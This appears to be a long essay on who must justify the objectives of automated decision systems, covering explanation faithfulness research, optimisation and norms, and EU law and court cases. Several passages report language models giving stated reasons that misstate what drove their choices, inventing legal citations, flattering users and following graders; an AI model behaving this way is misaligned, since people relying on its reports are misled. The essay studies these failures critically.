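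Reliabilists such as Juan Durán hold that people are justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable enough. On this view, a system's arguments add nothing to a good record. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and offers no arguments, while system B is right 80% of the time and argues its case. A reliabilist will say we should follow A when they disagree.

Defenders of the second model reply that it depends on what B's argument contains. A is wrong in 1% of cases, and B may have found a decisive reason to think this is one of them.

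We can work out how good the argument has to be. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the two systems make mistakes independently, A is right and B wrong in 0.99 × 0.2 = 19.8% of cases, and B is right and A wrong in 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8%. So when they disagree, A is right about 96% of the time.

Suppose a reader follows A unless B's argument convinces her, and B's argument convinces her in 90% of the disagreements where B is right. The result depends on how often B's argument convinces her when B is wrong.

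| How often a bad argument convinces her | Chance that B is right when she is convinced | How often she ends up with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 27% | 97.7% |
| 2% | 65% | 99.3% |
| Never | 100% | 99.7% |

If she always followed A, she would be right 99% of the time. Listening to B helps only if bad arguments convince her less than about 3.6% of the time. That standard is hard to meet when B writes a fluent essay on what would be best for a patient. It is much easier to meet when B argues that the patient is allergic to the drug A has recommended, because she can check the patient's notes.

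Both sides therefore seem partly right. B's argument can justify overruling A when it gives her something to check, but a good record is the better guide when the argument is only persuasive. A clinic could also use both, since the second model could argue for the output of a system that is right 99% of the time.

The reliabilist answer has a more basic limit, which is that a good record can justify trusting a measurement but not the choice of what to measure. Nobody can say that a system is right 99% of the time without a list of right answers. For a forecast of next year's bills, the clinic can get that list by waiting a year. For the question of who should get a place, people have to decide what counts as a right answer before anyone can count the mistakes. The algorithm that American hospitals used had a good record at predicting costs, but that record didn't support choosing patients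 by cost.

### Do a model's stated reasons move it?

Language models seem to both explain and justify their answers, because they can describe how they reached an answer while arguing for it. Researchers call such a description faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Several measurements from 2026 suggest that models' stated reasons are informative but often wrong.

The most direct test is to add something that influences a model's answer and see whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, then added hints to the questions, such as a user's suggestion that a certain answer is right. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

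These figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three methods of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The figures also depend on where researchers look. Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Someone refused a loan would probably see only the final answer.

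Another approach is to ask whether a model's explanation helps people predict what it will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed a predictor, itself a language model, how some other model had answered a question, for example whether a certain patient had heart disease. The predictor then guessed how that model would answer a similar question about a slightly different patient, first without seeing the model's explanation and then with it. They measured:

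gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor improves from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that is not available from outside.

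However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to either let a car kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It didn't swerve, explaining that its principle is not to intervene when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The men died both times, so the principle of inaction can't have decided its choice.

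Explanations may help less outside such clear-cut choices. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines mistakes and odd behaviour in response to open-ended requests, and finds that ordinary models' explanations did not help predictors. Training the models to explain themselves better helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims about themselves that were often false.

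A model's stated reason for rejecting an option is often that something is missing, so researchers can test the reason by adding what is missing. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to answer questions by choosing among short profiles of films and people. One model rejected a film on the grounds that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice and gave the same reason.

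Over many such cases, the results were mixed. In one set of tests, with three models and four options, the relevant sentence was about three and a half times as likely as the irrelevant one to be the only one that changed the model's choice. With six options, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Rastogi's strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when added to the option the model had named than to one it hadn't mentioned. So some of the effect came from drawing attention to an option, regardless of the sentence's content. In about 32% of cases where a model made a specific complaint, the profile contained what the model had described as missing.

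Asking for reasons can also change the decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) describes an experiment on affordable housing in which asking models for a rationale before their answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of their main choices. A rationale that comes first may therefore affect the answer, though not necessarily in the way it appears to. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that written reasoning tends to reflect how a model reached its answer when the model needed that reasoning to get there. On easier questions, a model may settle on its answer early and go on producing reasoning that doesn't affect it.

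*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) sensibly proposes treating a plausible rationale as evidence that a model can write rationales, and requiring separate evidence that the rationale explains the decision.

### When the reasons are good anyway

Suppose a model gives a good reason for its decision, but something else caused the decision. If the only question is whether to choose B, this doesn't matter, because B's six healthy months count in B's favour whether or not the model used them.

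When a program will be used repeatedly, it matters a great deal whether it applies the same standard in each case. Imagine a bank whose software refuses Sam, who is Black and has a credit score of 680, and whose letter to him cites a minimum score of 720. For similar white applicants, the software usually applies a minimum of around 660. Either minimum would be reasonable on its own, so every letter the bank sends gives a respectable reason, and nobody could discover the discrimination by reading just one of them.

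Those who favour automated justification accept that this would be unjust, and they recommend regular audits that compare the reasons the system gives in different cases. This seems to be the right remedy, because giving a reason for one decision commits a decision-maker to treating similar cases the same way, and an auditor can test that commitment without looking inside the model. Mayne and colleagues exposed an inconsistency in GPT-5.2 by swapping the men and the women, and the bank's auditors could similarly change Sam's race on the form.

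The clinic could do this too. If its program reports that C missed out because B would gain more months, the staff can raise C's expected gain from two months to seven and run the program again. If it still chooses B, B's larger gain was a good reason to choose B, but the program didn't base its choice on it.

Some philosophers think that acting for the right reason is valuable in itself. Knoks and Slavkovik describe someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most of its doctors have brown eyes. The gift does as much good as any other, but the giver has not responded fittingly to the situation, because the people who are dying played no part in the decision. It isn't obvious that we should hold software to this standard. If a program chose someone for irrelevant reasons but could be relied on to choose well in every similar case, that person would have little to complain about.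 In practice, though, a program that responds to the wrong things will usually make bad choices once those things stop coinciding with the right ones.

### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems trained by optimisation can't act for normative reasons, however good their output looks. One of Sarma's examples is the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it had said yes. In Sarma's view, ChatGPT produced the kind of text its training had rewarded, rather than lying or malfunctioning, and the lawyers' mistake was to treat it as a witness who felt bound to tell the truth.

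The argument has four steps:

1. To be governed by norms, a system must treat some boundaries as impossible to trade away for other benefits, and it must be able to stop when it is about to cross one.
2. A system that does nothing but maximise an objective puts everything on one scale and always takes the option with the highest score, so it can do neither.
3. Language models trained on human ratings do nothing but maximise an objective.
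4. So these models can't be governed by norms. They can only imitate systems that are.

Sarma intends this as a proof that would hold for any such system, however capable it became. The argument therefore depends on every step being secure.

Step 1 is stricter than it may appear. People often trade norms off against each other. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child has responded well to both obligations. Sarma requires only that some boundaries are absolute, but a person who thought a great enough good could outweigh any rule would still seem to respond to reasons.

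Sarma also holds that the ability to stop can't rely on inference, because a mind that checks its reasoning by more reasoning would need another check on that reasoning, and so on forever. The alarm that triggers a stop must instead work like pain, which makes people pull their hand off a stove before they think. But such an alarm can also fail, as pain does in people with nerve damage, so it doesn't remove the need to trust something unchecked. It is also hard to see how, without reasoning, it could detect the violations Sarma cares about. Sarma insists that norms depend on context in ways no list of rules can capture, and noticing, for example, that a legal brief makes a claim without enough evidence takes a good deal of thought.

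In support of step 2, Sarma imagines a system that scores factual accuracy at 100 and user satisfaction at 10. It will give up accuracy as soon as doing so yields 101 units of satisfaction. This is true of that system, but a single scale doesn't always force such a trade. Take the clinic's rule of reserving a place for whoever has waited longest, and suppose its program maximises:

score = healthy months − 1,000 × rules broken

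No pair of patients gains more than 11 months, so a pair that breaks the rule scores at most −989, while every pair that keeps it scores at least 3. As long as nobody can gain 1,000 months, the program will never break the rule, whatever the nurses forecast. If the clinic wrote the rule as a constraint instead, the program would not break it for any number of months. The clinic could also include "stop and call a nurse" among the program's options.

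Sarma anticipates these moves, arguing that a large penalty is still a penalty and that a filter somebody else attaches to a system is external management. A human pilot whose instruments contradict each other, by contrast, abandons the plan because it would be wrong to go on, not because stopping scores higher. This difference in why the pilot stops may well be important, but the mathematics of maximisation doesn't prevent a system from stopping in the same situations.

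Step 3 is the weakest, because a model trained to maximise a score doesn't necessarily maximise it when it runs. Developers train these models by optimisation, and at one stage they reduce people's many preferences to a single score, as Sarma points out. But once training is over, the model's parameters are normally fixed. It uses them to calculate how likely each possible next word is and then picks one, often with some randomness and usually without calculating the score.

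Sarma's own account of human beings shows the gap. Critics might object that natural selection also optimises, so the argument would rule out human agency too. Sarma replies that evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but it produced creatures whose mechanisms follow their own logic. People enjoy sugar and friendship without calculating how many descendants these will bring. Selection shaped the mechanisms that let us override our impulses, but it doesn't govern them now.

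The same could be true of a trained model. Its training may have rewarded honest answers and produced a mechanism that checks claims against evidence without referring to reward. Sarma says that maximisation determines every step in these models, but that claim is in dispute, and it doesn't follow from the fact that developers trained them by maximising. The video-game program that learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there, is a simple counterexample, because optimisation produced it and yet it did not pursue what it had been rewarded for.

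How far a given model pursues reward therefore seems to be an empirical question. The tests on o3 support this, since later versions followed the grader much more closely than early ones did. If step 3 were true by definition, training could not have made that difference.

None of this shows that today's models respond to norms. A model might fail to maximise anything and still have no grasp of why it should tell the truth. Sarma cites well-documented failures, including models that flatter users, invent facts and drop refusals when someone words a request cleverly. These are good reasons not to treat a model's assurance as testimony. But people also flatter, make things up and give in to pressure, and Sarma describes them as agents who violate norms they could have kept. Because the failures look similar, they can't by themselves show that models lack an ability people have.

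### Keeping the reasons separate

Engineers could represent reasons explicitly instead of relying on what training happens to produce. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a design that separates deciding what is permissible from deciding what works best. A moral module uses a written set of reasons to work out which kinds of action are permitted. A decision module, which can be any AI system, picks the most effective of these. A guard blocks the chosen action if it isn't of a permitted kind. A person or committee, called the moral advisor, corrects the reasons when the system gets a case wrong.

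In one example, an AI therapist starts with a reason to protect private information and a reason to follow a patient's wishes, and the second takes priority over the first. A patient then writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. The system's moral module classes his location as private, so the system tells nobody. The advisor objects that the risk was foreseeable and that the system should have reported it. The module then adds foreseeable risk as a reason to report, which takes priority over privacy.

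This has a clear advantage over asking a language model to explain itself, because the reasons on the list are the ones that limit what the system may do. If someone deletes the new reason, the system will go back to protecting the patient's location. The patient's family could read the list, find the reason they object to and ask the advisor to change it. A list of separate reasons can also show that smoking is good for someone in one way and bad in another, which Knoks and Slavkovik complain a single reward number can't do.

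Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design's limits with another version of the case, in which the patient adds, "please do not intervene in my plan!" The system now has a reason to report the danger and a reason to respect his wish, and nobody has ranked the two, so the moral module permits either action. The module that looks for the most effective option then chooses between them. It might estimate how likely he is to go through with his plan, or how each choice would affect its own goal. So when the patient's life may depend on which reason is stronger, the system decides by optimisation.

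The advisor could settle this case by ranking the two reasons, but there will always be conflicts nobody has foreseen. A safer design might stop and call a human whenever its reasons conflict and the stakes are high. Before any of the reasons apply, the system also has to recognise that a message describes a foreseeable risk. A neural network may do that part, and its classifications are usually hard to explain. Jahn and colleagues report two small proof-of-concept systems and are still building the full version they plan to evaluate.

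Sarma regards GRACE as support for the incompatibility argument, since an optimiser that could respond to norms itself wouldn't need a separate moral module. But this reasoning applies only to the optimiser, not to the whole system. Sarma thinks people can respond to norms partly because one part of the brain can override reward signals from another, yet nobody concludes that the person is merely managed from outside. Sarma also concedes elsewhere that whether an added component gives a system the missing ability is an empirical question about each design.

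If the clinic adopted something like GRACE, it could give C a place because she had waited longest, and that would be both a good reason and the actual reason she got it. The program could then fill the other place by maximising healthy months. If C asked why a long wait should count for so much, the system could only show her the entry on its list, and she would have to ask the people who wrote it.

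## Who must answer for the objective, and to whom?

Somebody has to defend the objective that a program pursues, but it is often unclear who. For example, a clinic's staff may say they only followed the program's score, while the company that sold the program may say it only did what the clinic ordered.

### How a number can hide a choice

According to Nguyen in *Objectivity Laundering*, an extract from the book *The Score* (2026), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials often rely on numbers, even obviously flawed ones, because numbers look objective and so let officials avoid responsibility. For example, an official who rejects an application because of a score can blame the score instead of having to defend her own judgement.

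Institutions can make a value judgement look like a fact by passing it through enough correct arithmetic. Nguyen calls this objectivity laundering. It resembles money laundering, in which criminals pass dirty money through enough clean transactions to hide where it came from.

One way to avoid answering for an objective is to bury the value judgement under calculations. In 1948 the US National Park Service wanted to compare the costs and benefits of building in its parks. It could estimate the profits of local businesses fairly objectively, but it also needed a figure for what visitors gained from their visits, and it chose 12.5 cents per visitor per day. At that rate, a million visitor days are worth $125,000. At a dollar a day they would be worth $1 million, which could easily change which roads and campsites looked worth building. The result depended on somebody's decision about what natural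 beauty is worth, however careful the rest of the calculation was.

The other is to replace something complicated with something simple that really is objective, which Nguyen calls a bait and switch. One of Nguyen's students offered weight loss as an objective measure of health. Scales measure weight objectively, but someone still had to decide that weight could stand for health. Wine critics do something similar by tasting without food. This makes their scores more consistent, but the scores leave out how well a wine goes with dinner, which for many people is the point of drinking it.

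Using predicted cost to stand for need is a misleading substitution of this kind. The bills are accurate, but somebody had to decide to treat them as a sign of need.

Nguyen's account does exaggerate in places. One of the examples is the discount rate, the rate at which a calculation reduces the value of future money:

present value = future sum ÷ (1 + discount rate)

Suppose a $1,000 investment in a chocolate factory will return $1,100 in a year. Discounted at 5%, that return is worth about $1,048 today, so the investment is worth making. At 20%, it is worth about $917, so the investment isn't worth making. Nguyen says no rate is objectively correct, because the choice depends on how much we value the future. But an investor who can borrow at 5% has a good factual reason to use a rate close to 5%. The value judgement is much larger when a government decides how much to spend now on people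 who haven't been born. The word "laundering" also suggests an intention to deceive, but many people who use a bad proxy believe in it.

### Numbers that anyone can check

Published numbers can also restrain the people who use them. According to Nguyen, the historian Mary Poovey traced modern ideas of objectivity to double-entry bookkeeping. Before it, people trusted a fact because they trusted whoever reported it. Bookkeeping's mechanical rules let anybody check a merchant's sums without judging the merchant's character. NICE's published threshold restrains its committees in the same way.

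Another example comes from Australia, where the government looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each claimant's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then had no work and claimed benefits for the other half. The formula would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and the government could bill her for benefits she was entitled to. Vredenburgh (2022) points out in *The Right to Explanation* that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes in their own cases without knowing anything else about how the government had handled their files.

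But the formula restrained only the officials who applied it. The people who chose it were free to choose a bad one, which then failed many people in the same way. Publishing a metric makes it harder to depart from and easier to criticise, but somebody still has to answer the criticism.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

According to Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, one party is accountable to another for an action if it must justify the action to them and may face a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. A bank that publishes fifty pages about its lending model and ignores every complaint is transparent but not accountable.

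A bank and an applicant it has refused may disagree about what counts as an adequate reason. The bank may point to its model's record, while the applicant may think it wrong to judge her by how other people have behaved. Accountability is a formality if the bank's standards always decide the matter, but always deferring to the applicant's would let anyone veto a refusal.

Binns's solution is public reason, an idea best known from John Rawls. On this view, people who exercise power must be able to justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or wider philosophy. A landlord who turns away tenants because of their religion fails this test, and so does a program that has learned to do the same from the landlord's past choices. Public reason also limits complaints, because someone whose religion used to help them get flats can't object when a new program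 stops favouring them.

This approach focuses on the objective. Binns suggests that knowing whether a search engine is designed to favour popular, authentic or new results may matter more than knowing exactly how it finds them. A company that has to justify its system in public must also work out what the system is for and what limits should apply to it, which it might otherwise never do.

Public reason is good at ruling out objectives but less good at choosing between those that remain. The clinic couldn't defend giving places to the director's friends, but it could defend either putting the sickest first or gaining the most healthy months, because reasonable people hold both views. B and C could therefore each have a respectable argument for the same place.

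Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) object in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that Rawls meant public reason mainly for fundamental questions, such as which rights citizens should have. Designers of automated systems face much more detailed questions, such as how to weigh detaining people who would not reoffend against releasing people who would. Reasonable people will answer these differently, partly because they disagree about how prison affects people's jobs, health and families. Binns calls public reason only a partial answer, but it is still valuable because it can rule out the worst objectives.

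### Being able to argue your own case

Vredenburgh starts from what people need to look after their own interests. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officials arrest, prosecute and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. In Washington, D.C., a maths teacher, Sarah Bax, saw colleagues lose their jobs because of a scoring model that nobody could explain to them. In both cases, people lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to have a say in the rules, plan one's life around them, and challenge mistakes and unfairness.

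Vredenburgh argues that this interest gives people a right to explanation. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only tolerable burdens. The right to explanation applies to institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, such as courts and welfare offices, and to private institutions that control important goods.

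Someone planning ahead needs to know what generally causes the result she wants, such as what makes people more likely to repay a loan. If she wants to object, or to influence the rules, she needs to know what the rules are and the main reasons for them. Vredenburgh calls this second kind of information a normative explanation, and it amounts to a simple justification.

People can't easily challenge a proxy until they know what it is a proxy for. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency responsible. Vredenburgh observes that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. An applicant who finds out that a low credit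 score cost her a job may not realise that the employer was using it as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful one.

The obvious objection is that simple explanations may be inaccurate, accurate ones may be too hard to understand, and tailoring an explanation to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh replies that decision-makers need only outline their rules, and that people should have free access to experts who can help them, as welfare caseworkers sometimes do. Institutions shouldn't use a process that imposes serious harms and is too opaque for people to learn how to comply with it.

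This right requires less than public reason does. An employer that says "we reject people with bad credit because they are untrustworthy" has explained itself in Vredenburgh's sense, because it has stated its rule and its reason, even though the reason is poor. The explanation gives rejected applicants something definite to argue against.

### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, worries that explaining decisions to individuals can increase an institution's power over them. For example, a child-protection program might tell two parents that they could keep their child if they moved house and gave up alcohol. The parents would know what to do but not why these changes matter, and they would have little choice except to obey. Presenting the problem as a fault in the parents would also make people less likely to look for faults in the program.

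A different drawback of publishing all the technical details is that mainly experts can use them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about the software that helps it decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. It published its methods and much of its data, and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the software is biased, and in Pamuk's view, county officials have not publicly explained to the families most affected which trade-offs they made and why.

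Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole. They should explain why it optimises a particular metric, how well it does so, and how it changes who gains and who loses. This justification would be a political process, in which the public could question the officials' values and remove those responsible.

The main example is from 2020, when the pandemic forced the British government to cancel A-level exams, which largely decide who goes to which university. The exam regulator in England assigned grades with an algorithm based mainly on each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Nearly 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools did worst.

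Officials had said they were trying to avoid grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, so people could see that the unfair results followed from a choice. People protested, and the head of the regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department left their jobs. Pamuk says that the algorithm was properly authorised and did not break discrimination law. A student who knew only that a higher ranking would have improved her grade would have missed the main problem, which was that her result depended on how well earlier students at her school had done.

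It is hard to know how much the official justification contributed to the protests. Students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, and many would probably have protested anyway. But the justification did make it easier to trace the results to the people who had set the goals.

Public acceptance is also an imperfect test of whether a justification is good. Alexis Tsoukiàs helped build a model for a large Italian company that was buying software. The company's IT manager almost rejected the model as too complicated, then accepted it on learning that it ran on a spreadsheet. In *What is legitimate decision support?*, Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022) therefore set two conditions for legitimate advice. Its justification must convince the people concerned, and the adviser must actively look for as many different counterarguments as possible. The second condition makes it harder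 for a merely reassuring justification to succeed.

### Who was entitled to decide?

Suppose you are an excellent investor and your friend keeps wasting her money. You are not entitled to take over her bank account, even though you would manage her finances more accurately than she does, and would do it fairly and for her benefit.

Stone and Mittelstadt use this example to argue that much of the debate about automated decisions has overlooked why particular people should have the power to make them. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how people use their power, and choosing a good objective concerns what they use it for, but neither establishes that they should have it. When American courts began using COMPAS to help decide whom to detain before trial, the company that made it gained an influence over people's liberty that had belonged to the state. Making COMPAS more accurate would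 not have shown that the company was entitled to that influence.

This objection concerns who decides, and the decision itself may still be justified. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an illegitimate power can sometimes be used justifiably. The apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, but it was still right to enforce the law against murder. They also accept that many organisations already have the authority to make the decisions they automate. An insurer legally permitted to set premiums doesn't necessarily need new permission to set them with a computer. The problem arises when automation gives power to someone new, or gives an existing decision-maker a new kind of power. If the clinic's staff let a software company choose the objective, for instance, the company is making a decision that patients thought their doctors would make.

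Consent could give decision-makers the entitlement they lack, but only if people understand what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. A defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use COMPAS. Poor people tend to have the fewest alternatives, so their consent would often provide the weakest justification.

Stone and Mittelstadt have more hope for democratic authorisation, in which everyone has an equal influence over who holds power and on what terms. Voters would not have to settle technical details. Legislatures already decide who may sell insurance and forbid insurers to discriminate, without setting individual premiums. Real democracies fall well short of equal influence, but Stone and Mittelstadt think an imperfect process can still provide some legitimacy.

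### What a vote can settle

A vote can give the director a strong reason to adopt an objective, but it doesn't make the objective worth pursuing. Suppose the town that pays for the clinic votes by 60 to 40 to put need before benefit. The director should then have a strong reason to put need first, since the clinic belongs to the town. If C asks why the clinic uses this objective, the vote is a good answer. But if B asks why need should matter more than benefit, the vote shows only that sixty people thought it should. B wants to know the reasons they presumably had.

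The vote can't have been among those reasons, because it hadn't happened yet. If the town votes the other way next year, that will change what the director ought to do, but it won't make B's six healthy months more valuable.

Majorities can also choose badly. Meinard and Tsoukiàs imagine a majority that votes to deny a minority education and health insurance. Someone who cares only about procedure might call the decision legitimate, but it would still be terrible. Stone and Mittelstadt want democratic authorisation because it makes power more equal, but they say it doesn't guarantee good results.

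A vote is a poor measure of what people want, because each vote counts the same however much the voter cares, and many people vote for what they think is fair even when they would prefer something else for themselves. This weakens the objection, which those who base value on what people want might raise, that a vote shows what people want.

A vote does more to justify a decision when several objectives are all worth adopting. If any weight on need from 0.5 to 0.65 would be acceptable, and the clinic has to use one, then a fair vote for 0.6 gives the staff a reason to use 0.6. C would then get the second place instead of B, and the vote would be an important part of the justification. But the vote is enough to settle the weight only because there was already a good case for every weight in the range. So democratic authorisation mainly settles who may choose an objective. It can also decide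 between good objectives, and treating people as equals is valuable in itself, but a vote can't make a worthless objective worth adopting.

### What European law requires

Most of the European Union's law on automated decisions comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, people can usually give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Under Article 15, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

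The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives people scores that predict whether they will repay their debts. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor assessment from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA described in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. If that were right, SCHUFA would not have to explain the refusal, and the lender could not explain the score behind it because SCHUFA had calculated it.

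In its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Tajouri and colleagues say that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only fully automated systems, which are rare. After SCHUFA, that understates the rules' reach, because a score can count as the decision even when a person gives the final approval.

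In February 2025 the same court considered how much people are entitled to know. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. The explanation has to be understandable, so a complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

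The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Article 86 covers people who suffer serious adverse effects from a decision that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for judging creditworthiness, choosing job applicants, admitting students and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. The decision need not be fully automated. The person can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

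| Law or case | What it gives the person | How, or why? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Information about the logic and likely consequences | How the system decides |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from some automated decisions, and a chance to contest others | Neither directly, though a challenge may draw out reasons |
| SCHUFA (2023) | The same rights against whoever produces a decisive score | Neither directly, but it settles who must answer |
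| Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025) | An understandable account of the principles the company applied | How the system decided |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Mostly how the organisation decided |

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then. The most important change, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), was to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, among the remedies, so on a literal reading the right seems to have started in August 2026. But an organisation could reply that no system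 legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. People can rely on Article 86 with much more confidence from December 2027.

None of these rights clearly entitles a person to a justification of the objective. A clinic in the EU that chose patients by predicted cost could probably satisfy the Dun & Bradstreet ruling by telling C that it had done so, and that she would have tied with B if her predicted bills had been £2,000 higher. It would not have to explain why it favoured expensive patients. The phrase "the main elements of the decision" might one day be interpreted to include the reasons for the objective, but it doesn't plainly cover them.

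Other parts of the law come closer. The GDPR requires organisations to have a legitimate purpose for using personal data, and regulators can ask what it is. But this requirement is easy to meet, and cost, need and benefit would probably all satisfy it. Under the AI Act, companies that make high-risk systems will have to keep technical documents recording what the system "is designed to optimise for" and the rationale for their main design choices. That is very nearly what C wants, but companies have to show these documents to the authorities, and C has no general right to see them.

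Tajouri and colleagues find it odd that the AI Act is so concerned with accountability yet never requires a justification. But there are arguments for the omission. Judges may not be the right people to decide whether a clinic should put need before benefit, and a legal duty to give reasons can produce standard paragraphs that lawyers have approved in advance. Pamuk would rather have officials defend such choices in public hearings and elections. This works better for a government than for a bank, whose customers can't vote out its directors. For a bank, the demand for a justification would have to come mainly from regulators, who could use documents that customers can't see.

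### French university admissions

France shows how an institution can explain a system at length without answering the people it turns away. Its universities were traditionally open to everyone who finished school, but popular courses such as medicine, law and psychology often used lotteries to choose between equally good applicants when there were too many. In December 2017, France's highest administrative court found that these lotteries had no legal basis. The government replaced the national admissions system with a platform called Parcoursup in 2018.

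According to Tajouri and colleagues, Parcoursup uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which finds a stable matching, meaning that no student and course would both prefer each other to what they were assigned. Stability is desirable, but it depends on how the courses rank their applicants. The algorithm can find a stable matching whether a law faculty ranks applicants by grades or by height. A student who thinks the faculty ranked her unfairly will therefore learn nothing useful from an explanation of the algorithm.

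The authorities largely defend the algorithm by saying that it is more advanced than the old one, matches students to places efficiently, and complies with the law. Rejected applicants mostly don't dispute this. They believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice, and they want to know why she didn't get one. The answer is hard to find because each university, and sometimes each department, sets its own criteria. Some select applicants by hand and others use local algorithms.

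About 23,000 people appeal each year. Others write directly to a university, and a single department may receive between 500 and 1,000 such requests in a short time. At fifteen minutes each, a thousand replies would take 250 hours, so many applicants get a standard letter. In a clear example of Porter's argument, one head of a psychology department admitted that relying on grades rather than motivation was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams".

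Master's programmes may also give untrue reasons for their admissions decisions. Tajouri and colleagues cite research by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, in which the director of a law programme said it selected students by grades, although the regulations prohibited this. The only reason given on the official platform was that a rejected applicant's level was "satisfactory", while those admitted were "excellent". One rejected student with a very respectable record wanted to become a notary and had done internships in the profession. She felt that nobody had taken her plans into account.

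Tajouri and colleagues conclude that universities need a real dialogue with applicants, but doubt that universities have enough staff for it. They judge a justification by whether its recipient can accept it, which may be too strict a test here. If a course has a hundred places and two hundred excellent applicants, no honest reply will satisfy every applicant who believes that excellence entitles them to a place. But a department could publish its criteria and its reasons for them, such as why grades should count for more than internships. It would have to write this only once, and applicants could then object to the ranking itself.

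### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

An American lawsuit raises similar questions about the insurer UnitedHealth, which provides private plans under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with past ones to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota.

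Their complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that it pressured staff to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. UnitedHealth denies this and says the program is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

The complaint also alleges that the program has a 90% error rate, because more than nine in ten of the refusals that patients appeal against are overturned. But it also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. For 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower than 90%. It could also be high, since many sick and elderly people may not be able to appeal even when they are right.

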